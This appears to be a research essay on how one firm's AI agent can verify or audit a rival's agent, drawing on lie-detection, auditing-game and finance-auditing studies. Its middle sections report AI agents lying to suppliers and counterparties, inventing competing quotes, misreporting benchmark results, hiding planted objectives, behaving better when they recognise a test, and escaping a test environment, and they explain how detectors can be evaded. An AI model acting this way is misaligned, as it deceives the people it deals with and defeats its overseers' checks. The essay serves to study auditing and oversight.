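| Endorsement ("brief") | An industry body certifies that the vendor passed a security review | The vendor's standards may slip before the certificate expires |
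| Claim | The vendor's agent lists 99.9% uptime in its profile | Nobody has checked it |
| Proof | The vendor proves that its quote follows the formula | It covers only what the two sides can specify exactly |
| Stake | The vendor deposits money that it loses if its log is false | Someone has to detect and judge the falsehood |
| Reputation | Other clinics rate the vendor | Reviewers can lie or collude, and a bad vendor can return under a new name |
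| Constraint | The clinic's agent has no power to pay more than $24,000 | It limits the damage but doesn't show whether the vendor is honest |

Hu and Rong conclude that no single basis for trust is enough. They recommend stronger evidence as the possible harm grows, with proofs and stakes for the most serious actions and reputation only as a guide to whom to approach. They compared designs without testing them, but evidence from a working system supports their doubts about reputation. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) explains that ERC-8004, a proposed standard for agents on the Ethereum blockchain, offers client reviews for small tasks, and repeated computation, cryptographic proofs or attestation for large ones. *Attested Agent Payment Authorization* cites a study of the reviews on one network, which found that 93.8% of reviewers had never made a payment and that these reviewers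 wrote 94.9% of the feedback. The median cost of moving an agent's score was about a quarter of a cent. As of May 2026, the study could not confirm that anyone was using the part of the standard meant for stronger evidence in a live system.

A stake has to be large to deter a lie that is hard to detect. In the earlier inspection example, deterring a false uptime report worth $8,000 took frequent audits and a $40,000 penalty, and a deposit of that size is more than the clinic pays in a year. The vendor might offer one $40,000 deposit to cover 100 clinics, but it could then gain $800,000 by lying to all of them while risking only $40,000.

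*PACT* (Sharma, 2026) proposes a contract layer that holds payments in escrow, because the main protocols for passing tasks and payments between agents do not tie payment to proof that the work is complete. A program could release the money automatically after checking a proof of the price calculation. For uptime, the program would need someone to tell it whether the servers had been running, so escrow is only as reliable as the evidence used to release the payment.

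### A promise about next year's price

No existing proof fully covers the vendor's fourth claim, that it will not use what it learns in the talks to raise the clinic's price later. In the earlier example, the clinic's agent revealed its $24,000 limit before the two sides agreed on $21,000. The vendor could commit now to the program that will set the renewal price, with a list of permitted inputs that excludes the transcript of the talks. A year later it could prove that this program produced the quote. But a salesperson who read the transcript could have labelled the clinic a "premium" customer, and that label might be a permitted input. The vendor also can't prove that it has deleted every copy of the transcript, because proving that one file was deleted doesn't rule out copies elsewhere.

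The vendor could run its negotiating agent inside secure hardware, with an attested program that releases only the agreed price and erases everything else. This would keep the transcript from the sales staff, as long as nobody at the vendor tampered with the hardware. The vendor would still learn from the price that the clinic is willing to pay at least $21,000.

It would be simpler for the clinic to ask instead for a contract that limits next year's increase to 5%. The highest possible price would then be $22,050, and the clinic's agent could check the renewal quote with one multiplication. Xie makes a similar point about list prices, which let buyers verify a ceiling but reduce the seller's flexibility somewhat. A cap would not stop the vendor from using what it learned. If it would otherwise have charged $21,500, it could still ask for $22,050 because it knows the clinic can pay. But the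 clinic would lose at most $550 that year, compared with $2,500 if the vendor could charge the full $24,000.

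## Can an outside auditor tell when a rival's agent is deceiving it?

The clinic's agent can't prove much of what the vendor's agent says in a negotiation. If the vendor's agent writes that another clinic pays $32,000, or that it can't go below $26,000, the clinic's agent has no formula to recompute or log to check, so it has to judge whether the vendor's agent is lying or is disposed to lie.

### Lies told for profit

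Agents mislead each other in such talks even when nobody tells them to. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) had pairs of agents haggle over cheap goods such as rice and soap. In some trials, one agent knew both sides' reservation values, while the other knew its own and only a range for its opponent's. A judge model rated the better-informed agent's honesty from 0 for outright lies to 4 for full openness, with 2 for withholding facts without lying. All five models averaged between 1.0 and 1.3. They mostly misled the other side with technically true statements, though one seller running on Claude Opus 4.7 claimed a minimum price about $1 above its real one.

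The deception didn't help the sellers. When only the seller knew both values, Opus 4.7 sellers got 28% of the possible gains and the buyers got 69%. But Miceli-Barone and colleagues also trained a small model to maximise its profit, with no added reward for lying. Its profits rose and its honesty rating fell, by 0.35 points when it learned to buy and by up to 0.72 when it learned to sell. In one version, the average price ended above the buyer's limit. When one model learned both roles by playing against itself, its messages could stay as bland as before while its offers went past what the other side could accept, so someone who read only the messages would have noticed little.

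AI agents have lied more plainly in longer tasks. Andon Labs, a company that tests how AI agents run businesses, gives a model $500 and a simulated vending machine, and tells it to make as much money as it can in a year. In September, Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported that all three models lied to suppliers. In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda and had failed to get a discount to $1.00. It told a second supplier that it was already paying $1.00, and that supplier matched the price. GPT-6 Sol also sold customers stock that it had promised to withdraw, and Grok 4.7 refused most refunds. An earlier model, Opus 5, paid out $8.54 in refunds across six runs, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*.

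A model can do well without lying. GPT-6 Astra earned more than any of these models, averaging $15,515, and Andon Labs never saw it lie. But the clinic's audit of a vendor's agent may not remain valid if the vendor switches to a different model. In May, Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) described a Claude model that had largely stopped deceiving suppliers. A month later, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* described a newer Claude model that invented a competing quote.

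The clinic's own questions may make the vendor's agent more likely to lie. *Trilemma* (2026) found that agents often deceive someone or disclose private information when honesty, confidentiality and finishing the task conflict. Asking the vendor's agent for its lowest price creates this kind of conflict.

### Judging from the messages

Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in its context, or if its reasoning shows that it made the number up. Andon could check this because it ran the models and could read their reasoning. The soda supplier had only an email quoting a plausible price. The judge in the haggling experiments also had more information than any counterparty would, since it saw both sides' true reservation values.

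Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, tested how well a detector works with less information. For each of four open-weight models, they trained a small neural network to distinguish the model's honest replies from lies it told when instructed to deceive. The score is the chance that the detector rates a random lie as more suspicious than a random honest reply, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Given only the question and the reply, the detectors scored between 0.78 and 0.91, depending on the model.

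If the suspicion scores for lies and for honest replies follow two bell curves of equal width, and the clinic accepts false alarms on 10% of honest replies, the worst of these detectors would catch about 42% of lies and the best about 73%. A strong language model might do better, because the detectors relied on little more than which words appeared. But the lies concerned simple true-or-false statements, and an auditor can't use general knowledge to check whether a vendor's servers went down in March.

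Reading the messages can mislead experienced testers as well. In November, peralice tested Anthropic's new model on a benchmark for cheating (*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, 2026). The model's explanations were so convincing that peralice at first thought the automatic grader had flagged honest work by mistake. The code showed that the model had misreported the numbers its solutions used.

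Even a good detector will mostly accuse honest agents if few agents lie. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 vendors' agents lie, or 5%, and that the detector catches 80% of liars and wrongly accuses 10% of honest agents. It accuses 40 liars and 95 honest agents, so the share of accusations that are right is

40 / (40 + 95) ≈ 30%.

An accusation at this level is a reason to ask for the log, but a poor reason to abandon the deal. If a second check with the same error rates also flags the agent, the chance that it is lying rises to about 77%, provided the two checks make independent mistakes. The clinic also has to distinguish false alarms per message from false alarms per conversation. A detector with a 10% false-alarm rate for each message will flag at least one message in 88% of honest 20-message conversations.

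The detector is more reliable when it clears an agent than when it flags one. Only 10 of the 865 agents it clears are lying, so the chance that an agent is lying falls from 5% to about 1% once the detector clears it.

Even a perfect lie detector would find nothing if the agent unknowingly repeated a false figure from a doctored log. A vendor that knew its customers scanned for lies could therefore deceive them by hiding the truth from its own agent.

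### What more access adds

| Access | What the clinic's agent could do | What it could still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Messages only | Compare claims with each other and with public facts | A lie that fits everything else |
| Test queries | Pose as many different buyers and compare the replies | Behaviour that appears only with real buyers |
| Reasoning traces | See whether the agent had the true figure when it gave a false one | Anything that the agent does not write down |
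| Weights | Run the model and read its internal activity | Lies unlike those the detector learned from |
| Training data | Look for examples that teach the model to mislead buyers | Instructions that the vendor added later |

Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that black-box access, which covers the first two rows, is not enough for a rigorous audit. Later results suggest that whether it is enough depends on the question the auditor is trying to answer.

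Suppose the clinic wants to know whether the vendor's agent charges more to buyers who mention a large budget. Goyal and colleagues studied a similar problem, estimating how differently small classifiers treat two groups of people. Extra queries improved the estimates considerably, while access to the classifiers' internals rarely helped much. This makes sense because any difference in treatment shows up in the outputs. The clinic could invent pairs of buyers who differ only in their budgets. If quotes vary for other reasons with a standard deviation of $2,000, comparing four buyers of each kind gives a standard error of about $1,400, too large to reliably detect a $1,000 surcharge. With 100 of each, the standard error falls to about $280, small enough to detect it.

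The vendor could defeat this test by giving each invented buyer the quote meant for someone else. Goyal and colleagues also simulated developers who did this, reporting a classifier's answer to a different input. An auditor who saw only the answers did no better than guessing, however many queries it made. An auditor who could see every internal layer reached an average detection score of roughly 0.7. A cryptographic proof that a particular model answered a particular query would be more dependable, where the vendor can supply one.

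Reading a model's internal activity also helps detectors catch lies, at least the kinds they trained on. A language model processes text in a series of layers, each of which produces a long list of numbers. When Goyal and colleagues let their detectors read the layer closest to the output, the average score rose by 0.13, and with 3,000 labelled transcripts it reached 0.98. But on kinds of lies that the detectors had not trained on, such as a model denying that it knew an answer, the average fell to 0.67, even when they could read every layer. Under the same bell-curve assumption, a detector with that score catches only about a quarter of lies at a 10% false-alarm rate. The tests did not include any false sales claims.

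Such failures occur partly because a detector can learn to recognise something that merely tends to accompany the truth. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) introduces three tests that break these associations. In one, the model is told to add 7 and 6 and put the answer in square brackets. The right answer appears in round brackets and a wrong one in square brackets, so a detector that has learned to spot obedience will rate the wrong answer as more truthful. The eight existing detectors tested each failed at least one of the three tests. This weakness is a problem for the clinic, because a detector could mistake obedience for honesty when a vendor's agent quotes a false figure on instruction. A new detector by von Klinski and colleagues passed all three tests, so better training examples may solve part of the problem.

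### Searching for a hidden objective

An auditor has a harder job if it doesn't know what to look for. For a 2025 auditing game, Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in how its answers were graded, and to conceal this. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams discovered the objective, which they had not been told. According to Goyal and colleagues, a team with the weights and training data found it, and the team that could only send queries did not. That supports Casper and colleagues' argument, but only weakly, because the one unsuccessful team may have been less skilled or less lucky.

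Replacing the human teams with AI agents makes it possible to repeat such games many times. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reported in July 2025 that one such agent found 7 of 10 planted behaviours by holding hundreds of conversations at once. An unofficial summary with the same title reports that another agent, which could also analyse data and inspect the model's internals, won the auditing game only 13% of the time.

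In a larger comparison, Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours and extra training not to confess. An investigating agent running on the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each one and made ten guesses at the behaviour. It succeeded if any guess was right.

| What the investigating agent could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat and summaries from Petri, a tool that runs test conversations | 30.9% |
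| Chat and raw text completion, with a second model writing varied prompts | 58.0% |
| Chat and changes to internal activity meant to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

The best tool here was a black-box one. Tools that used a model's internal activity raised the average success rate from 40% to 47% on the models that were easiest to audit, but slightly lowered it on models trained more strongly not to confess. On the hardest group, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than about two percentage points.

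Access to a model's internals may still be useful despite these results. Sheshadri and colleagues found that their agent often ignored a helpful tool or followed a false lead from a noisy one. A stronger agent might avoid both mistakes. They also cite a 2025 experiment by Taylor and colleagues in which black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed.

The clinic would also have less access than the investigating agent had in the "black-box" setting. Even in ordinary chat, that agent could write the model's standing instructions, and the most successful tools let it choose how a reply began or have the model continue raw text. The clinic could normally do none of this with a vendor's sales agent. Allowing ten guesses is also generous, because an audit report with nine false accusations would not be convincing.

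One hidden behaviour resembles what a dishonest vendor might want. The model gave only positive feedback to people who said they worked at Anthropic, and treated everyone else normally. The investigating agent rarely noticed this through ordinary chat. When it could make the model write the user's side of a conversation, the model invented users from Anthropic, so the agent succeeded in 29 of 32 runs on two versions of the model. A sales agent that was honest only with buyers who looked like inspectors would be just as hard to catch through chat.

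The clinic does have one advantage over these investigators, because it already knows that it is worried about prices and downtime. Sheshadri and colleagues observe that testing a suspicion is much easier than thinking of the right one.

### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

Competitors have audited each other's models at least once. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic simultaneously published the results of tests each had run on the other's public models. Technology Magazine's *What Can We Learn from OpenAI & Anthropic's AI Safety Test?* reports that Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each company used its own internal tests, and both temporarily relaxed some external safeguards so the testers could study risky behaviour. Each gave the other access to its models but not to the weights.

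The tests put the models in simulated situations that invited misuse, flattery, sabotage or self-preservation. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that no model appeared seriously misaligned. Among OpenAI's models, o3 behaved best, while GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing to help with misuse, including requests for detailed instructions on making drugs. VentureBeat's *OpenAI Anthropic cross tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks* reports that both companies found that models that reason before they answer, including o3, o4-mini and Claude 4, resisted jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. General chat models such as GPT-4.1 were easier to misuse. o4-mini resisted jailbreaks but was more willing to help with misuse more broadly, so an auditor that ran only one kind of test would have misjudged it.

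The exchange shows that a competitor can find and publish real faults without seeing the weights. Anthropic also gave credit to one of OpenAI's models, so it was evidently not just looking for faults. But the conditions were unusually favourable. Both companies had agreed to the tests, neither was trying to sell the other anything, and each knew that the other was about to publish findings about its models. That gave both a reason to be fair, and perhaps to be gentle. The clinic, by contrast, has no product that the vendor would want to test in return.

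OpenAI and Anthropic do not appear to have repeated the exchange, but outside checks can also come from organizations that aren't competitors. In October 2025, Anthropic published *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) with an independent review by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

### Agents that recognise a test

An auditor who tests an agent assumes that it behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. This is doubtful for the newest models. peralice gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting shortcut, and it took the shortcut in 34% of attempts. The rate fell to 7% when peralice added a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line hardly affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative. Still, if an agent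 behaved like this and recognised half of an auditor's tests, the auditor would see it take the shortcut about 20% of the time, when the true rate was 34%.

Agents can also recognise a test without any such line. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news item, relays Andon Labs' account of how Fable 5.2 ran the simulated vending machine. The model recalled the paper that describes the test, including that each product has a set price elasticity. It suspected that bankrupt suppliers and complaining customers were traps. It placed only small orders, bargained weakly and finished twelfth. If its suspicions made it timid, the test may have understated its skill as well as its willingness to deceive.

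A model may recognise a test without saying so, and only someone with access to its internals can then look for signs that it has. When Anthropic did this for Claude Mythos 5.2, its tools linked the model's awareness of being tested to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. A clinic that could only exchange messages with the vendor's agent could not measure even how often such awareness was linked to a choice.

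Developers can try to make tests more realistic. Anthropic has measured how easily Petri's conversations can be told apart from real use, and whether giving the auditing agent resources from real deployments helps. A rival doesn't have those resources, but it can audit the agent during real business. For example, the clinic can audit the vendor's agent while negotiating for software it intends to buy, so there is no artificial test for the agent to recognise.

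One purchase gives a clinic only one observation, but clinics could pool theirs. If 100 clinics each checked one claim against their own records and found no lie, they could be 95% confident that the agent lies in fewer than 3% of such deals. This check works for claims about outages that the clinics would have noticed, but hardly at all for claims about the vendor's costs.

Developers who audit their own agents don't face the problem of access, but they have mostly tested easier cases. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person working with an auditing agent at Anthropic identified three models trained to sabotage the company and cleared two harmless ones. None of the saboteurs had learned to hide what it was doing, whereas an agent that lies to customers for profit has a strong incentive to hide its lies.

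### Why firms limit access

Companies resist deeper audits because the audits could expose trade secrets and personal data. Goyal and colleagues point out that even ordinary queries carry some risk, since outsiders have used them to extract training data, train copies of a model and find ways around its safeguards.

These worries are stronger when the auditor is also a counterparty. The reasoning trace that would show whether the vendor's agent lied about its minimum price probably also contains the minimum price. The clinic could learn from a few hundred test negotiations which arguments get the biggest discounts, whether or not it found any dishonesty. If the vendor rents its model from a developer, it can't show anyone the weights.

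A company may give outside investigators only limited access, even after a serious incident. In 2026, OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In the only outside investigation, described by Goyal and colleagues, three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices working on seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. A clinic with a complaint about downtime is unlikely to get better access.

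The clinic could ask for less than full access to the agent's internals. Goyal and colleagues got nearly all the benefit of internal access from a single layer, and a detector with that layer and 100 labelled transcripts did slightly better than one with 3,000 transcripts and no internal access. The vendor could run the clinic's lie detector beside its agent, inside secure hardware, and release only the suspicion scores, which would keep the weights and the minimum price private. But if the vendor could study the detector, it could train its agent to keep the scores low, so the clinic would have to keep the detector secret and replace it often.

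## What does finance show about who should check whom?

A vendor that won't open its systems to a customer may still let in an auditor it has chosen. Companies have long chosen the auditors who check their accounts, and in some places factories choose the ones who check their pollution. Economists have studied how these human auditors' honesty responds to changes in who hires them, who pays them and what they gain by finding a fault.

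### Auditors chosen by the firm they audit

The best evidence comes from a two-year experiment in Gujarat, India, which Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues describe in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Since 1996, Gujarat had required highly polluting plants to submit a yearly audit. Each plant hired and paid a private firm, which measured the pollutants in the plant's wastewater and chimney gases and reported to the state regulator. Under the rules, an audit firm could lose its certificate for a false report and could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants paid about $480 on average for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile factory cost about $800, so auditors were probably skipping many of the measurements.

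The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. At 240 of them, nothing changed. At the other 233, the researchers made four changes:

1. They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. They paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900 from a central pool.
3. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditor's readings.
4. In the second year, the fee depended on how well the auditor's readings matched the repeats. It ranged from $700 for the least accurate quarter of auditors to $1,050 for the most accurate half.

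Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles. Repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just under the limit, compared with only 19% of the repeat measurements. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a plant to be within the limit. The reform cut such false reports by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported higher pollution at the plants covered by the reform. The dishonesty therefore came mostly from the way plants hired and paid auditors, not from a few bad firms.

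The reformed plants also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, or between 0.11 and 0.14 if the most extreme readings are capped. The dirtiest plants made almost all of the reductions, and the share of readings within the limits hardly changed. This fits how the regulator punished violations. It threatened closure or cut off a plant's utilities in under 10% of cases when a reading was less than one and a half times the limit, but in more than 70% when a reading was over ten times the limit. Accurate reports seem to have changed behaviour only where a bad report led to a serious penalty.

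Frequent checks achieved less without such consequences. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo and colleagues, 2013), a separate report on the trial, gives preliminary results for plants that government inspectors visited about four times a year instead of two. Inspectors found more violations, but pollution did not fall significantly. An AI agent could likewise make audits cheap enough to repeat every week and still not reduce violations if nobody acts on its findings.

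The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because the researchers introduced them together. The auditors' readings rose sharply when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped. Duflo and colleagues think several of the changes would have failed alone. For example, a plant could still have paid a randomly assigned auditor for a good report if nobody had repeated the measurements. Gujarat made random assignment compulsory in 2015, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*.

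These changes made the auditors neutral toward the plants. They earned nothing extra for finding a violation, and overstating pollution would have hurt their accuracy score as much as understating it. The clinic, by contrast, gets a discount for every fault its agent can make the vendor admit. The Gujarat experiment shows how much a regulator can gain by making auditors neutral, but it didn't test whether auditors opposed to the plants would have done better.

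### Who exposes corporate fraud

American companies face both neutral and hostile scrutiny, so their frauds allow a rough comparison. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied 216 alleged frauds at companies with assets of more than $750 million between 1996 and 2004. They read about 800 news articles on each case to find out who first brought it to light. In 152 cases it was someone outside the company's management and board:

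| Who exposed the fraud | Share of the 152 cases |
|---|---|
| Employees | 17% |
| Short sellers | 14.5% |
| Financial analysts | about 14% |
| News media | 13% |
| Regulators of particular industries | 13% |
| Auditors | 10.5% |
| Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | 7% |

These figures come from the September 2009 version of the study. The 2007 working paper, which had a slightly different sample, put employees at 19% and the media at 14%. Both versions include only frauds that came to light, so they can't show how many frauds auditors prevented or how many nobody found. Most of the companies settled without admitting anything.

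Auditors had a duty to report fraud and better access to the accounts than almost anyone else outside management. But half of those who exposed a fraud lost the client within about a year, compared with about 15% of auditors when someone else exposed the fraud. Nor did they win noticeably more new clients to make up for the loss. Auditors also relied heavily on the company's records. The head of one large accounting firm described an audit as a check on financial statements "based on information that the company itself provides". The clinic's agent relies on the vendor in much the same way when it adds up the downtime in the vendor's log.

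Employees had even less reason to speak. Among those whose names became public, 82% said that they lost their jobs, left under pressure or had their duties changed significantly. Employees still exposed more frauds than any other group, probably because they came across the evidence in their ordinary work. Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls, had a much stronger motive but had to piece the fraud together from outside. Dyck and colleagues estimate that access to inside information made someone 15 percentage points more likely to be the one who exposed a fraud. The effect disappeared when they gave more weight to the biggest frauds, presumably because a large enough fraud is worth a long search. A nine-hour outage at a small software company does not justify a long search, so access may matter more to the clinic than it did to investors in Enron.

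Rewards can encourage insiders to report fraud. Under the US False Claims Act, a person who reveals a fraud against the government can receive 15% to 30% of the money the government recovers. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care, where the government pays many of the bills, and 14% in other industries. Health care did not have a higher share of frivolous lawsuits. If the vendor overcharged the clinic by $8,000, a similar reward would be at most $2,400, and few engineers would risk their jobs for that. If the vendor overcharged 100 clinics by that amount and they pooled their claims, the reward could reach $240,000. The clinics might learn more this way than by each buying a better auditing agent.

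Stricter duties may also have helped auditors catch fraud. After the Enron scandal and a new standard that gave auditors more responsibility for detecting fraud, their share of the cases rose from 6% to 24%. The SEC's share rose from 5% to 10%. Several rules changed at about the same time, and auditors had just watched the accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapse, so it is hard to tell how much of the increase the standard caused.

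### Auditors who profit from bad news

A short seller borrows a share, sells it and hopes to buy it back for less. If the share sells for $50 and falls to $35 after the short seller reveals a fraud, the profit is $15 minus the cost of borrowing. The short seller is the closest thing in finance to a rival auditor, because they have no duty to the company and earn more when the news is worse.

Karpoff and Lou studied companies that the SEC had taken action against and found that misconduct came to light faster at those with more short selling. Short sellers may have sped up the discovery, or they may have chosen companies whose frauds were about to come out anyway.

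A randomised experiment could separate these explanations, and the SEC ran something close to one. In a pilot between 2005 and 2007, it lifted a restriction on short selling for a third of the companies in the Russell 3000, an index of large American companies. *Short Selling and Earnings Management* (Fang, Huang and Karpoff, 2016) reported that these companies manipulated their earnings less during the pilot and returned to their earlier levels of manipulation when it ended. They were also more likely to be caught for frauds they had begun before the pilot. These results looked like strong evidence that the threat of hostile scrutiny keeps companies honest.

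Black, Desai and colleagues (2022), in *The SEC's Short-Sale Experiment*, give good reasons to doubt it. The restriction had mainly stopped short sellers from selling below the last price, which hardly matters to someone who builds up a position over weeks. Lifting it led to no detectable rise in the number of shares sold short. Black and colleagues also found no signs that managers feared the change, such as complaints to the SEC or to reporters. They then re-examined four studies of the pilot, including the one by Fang and colleagues, using a method fixed in advance. None of the 23 outcomes they tested showed a statistically significant effect in the predicted direction. They could reproduce the earnings result with the original data and code, but it depended heavily on the choice of sample and method.

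The pilot therefore provides little evidence either way about whether hostile auditors deter fraud, because it barely changed how much hostile scrutiny companies faced. More than 60 papers had reported that it affected outcomes ranging from investment to workplace safety.

Short sellers can also abuse their position through "short and distort" schemes, in which they bet against a company, spread false claims about it and buy the shares back before the price recovers. In *Looking Under the Hood of Activist Fraud Campaigns*, Ahn, Bushman and Patatoukas looked for this pattern in campaigns where short sellers publicly accused companies of fraud. In a third of the campaigns, the share price fell and rebounded within five days. But these companies did no better in the long run than the other targets, and they found no systematic sign that short sellers rushed to buy back before the rebound, so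 most of the accusers probably believed what they published.

The size of a short seller's bet also indicated how serious the accusation was. A year after the accusation, companies that short sellers had bet against heavily had returns 25 percentage points lower than those they had bet against lightly. Heavy bets also preceded more restated accounts and lawsuits. Similarly, the clinic could take a competing vendor's report of an outage less seriously if the competitor refused to stake a deposit on it.

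An accuser can mislead without inventing any facts. *Federal jury finds Citron Research founder Andrew Left guilty of securities fraud* (The American Bazaar, 2026) reports that a Los Angeles jury convicted the short seller in June 2026. According to *做空中概股成名的香橼研究创始人获罪 刑期最高265年* (Caixin, 2026), Left would publicly recommend selling a share and then quickly buy it, or recommend buying and immediately sell, and made $21 million this way. The case was about trades that contradicted his own advice, not about whether his criticisms of the companies were true. Other short sellers have become more careful about what they disclose. *After Andrew Left's Conviction, Short Sellers Rewrite the Fine Print* (Institutional Investor) reports that Muddy Waters now warns readers that it may start closing "possibly all" of its bet as soon as it publishes.

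The clinic's agent could mislead the vendor in a similar way. It might call a ten-hour outage a reason to cancel the deal even though the clinic has instructed it to sign at any price below $23,000. The outage would be real, and the agent would be bluffing only about how much the outage mattered. That is ordinary bargaining between two companies, but if the agent published its finding, other clinics might cancel contracts they would have been better off keeping.

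### Competing to please the firm being judged

Credit ratings are a reason not to assume that competing auditors will keep each other honest. Companies that borrow by selling bonds pay agencies to rate how likely they are to repay, and investors use the ratings for free. For decades two agencies, Moody's and Standard & Poor's, dominated the business. Then Fitch's share of ratings in the typical industry grew from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third in 2007.

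*How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) compared industries where Fitch grew quickly with those where it grew slowly. Where Fitch had a larger share, the two older agencies gave higher ratings, and those ratings predicted default less well. In one estimate, when Fitch's share was low, companies that Standard & Poor's rated as risky were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those it rated as safe. The ratio was only 2.2 when Fitch's share was high.

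Becker and Milbourn suggest that competition made a good reputation less valuable to rating agencies. Suppose an agency can earn an extra $100,000 by inflating a rating, with a 10% chance that it gets caught and loses its future profits. If those profits are worth $2 million, the expected loss is $200,000, which is more than the agency would gain. If a competitor takes enough business to reduce those profits to $800,000, the expected loss falls to $80,000, and the agency can expect to make money by inflating the rating.

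Fitch may instead have grown fastest in industries where ratings were getting worse for other reasons. Becker and Milbourn tried to rule this out, partly by using only the growth that Fitch's 1995 market shares predicted. *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2015) re-examined the question using its own correction, so the figures are better treated as a warning than as a measure of the damage competition does.

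The rating agencies competed for business from the companies they rated. Similarly, if the vendor can choose among five auditing services, each has a reason to be slightly more lenient than the others. If the clinic chooses, the services compete to find faults, or at least to appear to find them. Adding auditors therefore helps the clinic only if the vendor doesn't choose which one to use.

### What changes when the auditor is an AI agent

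The lesson about who hires and pays the auditor should apply almost unchanged to AI auditors, because the company operating the agent wants to be hired again. That company could even find it easier to be lenient. An audit firm in Gujarat needed staff who were willing to write down false readings, whereas an operator could tell its agent to report only "clearly material" faults when it audits customers who might leave.

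AI agents also make it cheaper to shop for a good report. Suppose each audit has a 30% chance of missing the vendor's nine-hour outage. A vendor that runs ten independent audits and shows the clinic only the best one has a 97% chance of getting at least one clean report:

1 − 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.97.

Ten audits by humans would cost ten fees and take months, but agents might finish them in an afternoon. Random assignment would prevent the vendor from running many audits and showing the clinic only the best one, provided the vendor had to accept the one auditor it was given. Otherwise, the clinic could insist that the vendor register each audit before it starts and disclose every result.

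Repeat checks also work for agents, but only if the second checker collects its own evidence, as the engineering colleges in Gujarat did when they took their own samples of air and water. If a second agent reads the same vendor log as the first, the same false entries can mislead both. To check uptime independently, somebody would have to measure the service from outside on randomly chosen days and compare the results with what the auditing agent reported for those days.

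Other findings depend on what people stand to lose or gain. The accuracy bonus and the threat of losing a certificate worked on firms that wanted next year's income. Journalists who exposed a fraud were more likely to get a better job than colleagues in similar positions. Dyck and colleagues think about a third of the identified employees who spoke up did so partly to avoid liability. An agent has no career, licence or savings to lose, so these incentives have to apply to the company that operates it. For example, the operator could earn more when repeat checks confirm its agent's findings, and lose its right to sell audits after a set number of false findings.

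An agent also can't lose its job or be shunned by colleagues, as employees who speak up usually are. If nobody has told it to keep quiet, it may report a fault that an employee would be afraid to mention. But its operator can lose the account, as half of the auditors who exposed a fraud did. A clinic that wants to predict how frank an auditing agent will be should therefore find out who can cancel the operator's contract and how much of the operator's income comes from that customer.

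## What does the checking of shared software show?

Auditors of company accounts rely on records that the company supplies, but an auditor of software can often examine the software itself. The vendor's third claim is that it built the delivered program from the code that reviewers examined. The clinic can copy that program, disassemble it and run it a thousand times on invented patients without the vendor's help. Agents with different employers can also examine identical copies and compare what they find. If rival auditing fails under these conditions, it is unlikely to work on promises about next year's price, which can't be tested this way.

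Even here, access is limited. The reviewers may have seen the vendor's code under a confidentiality agreement, and many licences forbid customers to reverse-engineer a program. Outsiders can't check the part that runs on the vendor's servers without something like hardware attestation. Most of the evidence therefore comes from open-source software, which anyone may read and which most commercial products contain.

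### Comparing independent builds

Developers write source code that people can read, and a compiler turns it into a program that people mostly can't. In 2020, attackers took advantage of this at SolarWinds, a maker of network-management software. They got into the system that compiled its product and swapped in their own code during the build. The company then signed the result and sent it to up to 18,000 customers, while its stored source code looked clean.

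Reproducible builds are meant to catch this. Several parties compile the same source with the same tools and compare the fingerprints of the results. Ordinary builds often differ for harmless reasons, such as a compiler that writes the time of day into the program, so developers must remove these differences first. Debian, a volunteer-maintained version of Linux, has done so for more than 90% of its packages.

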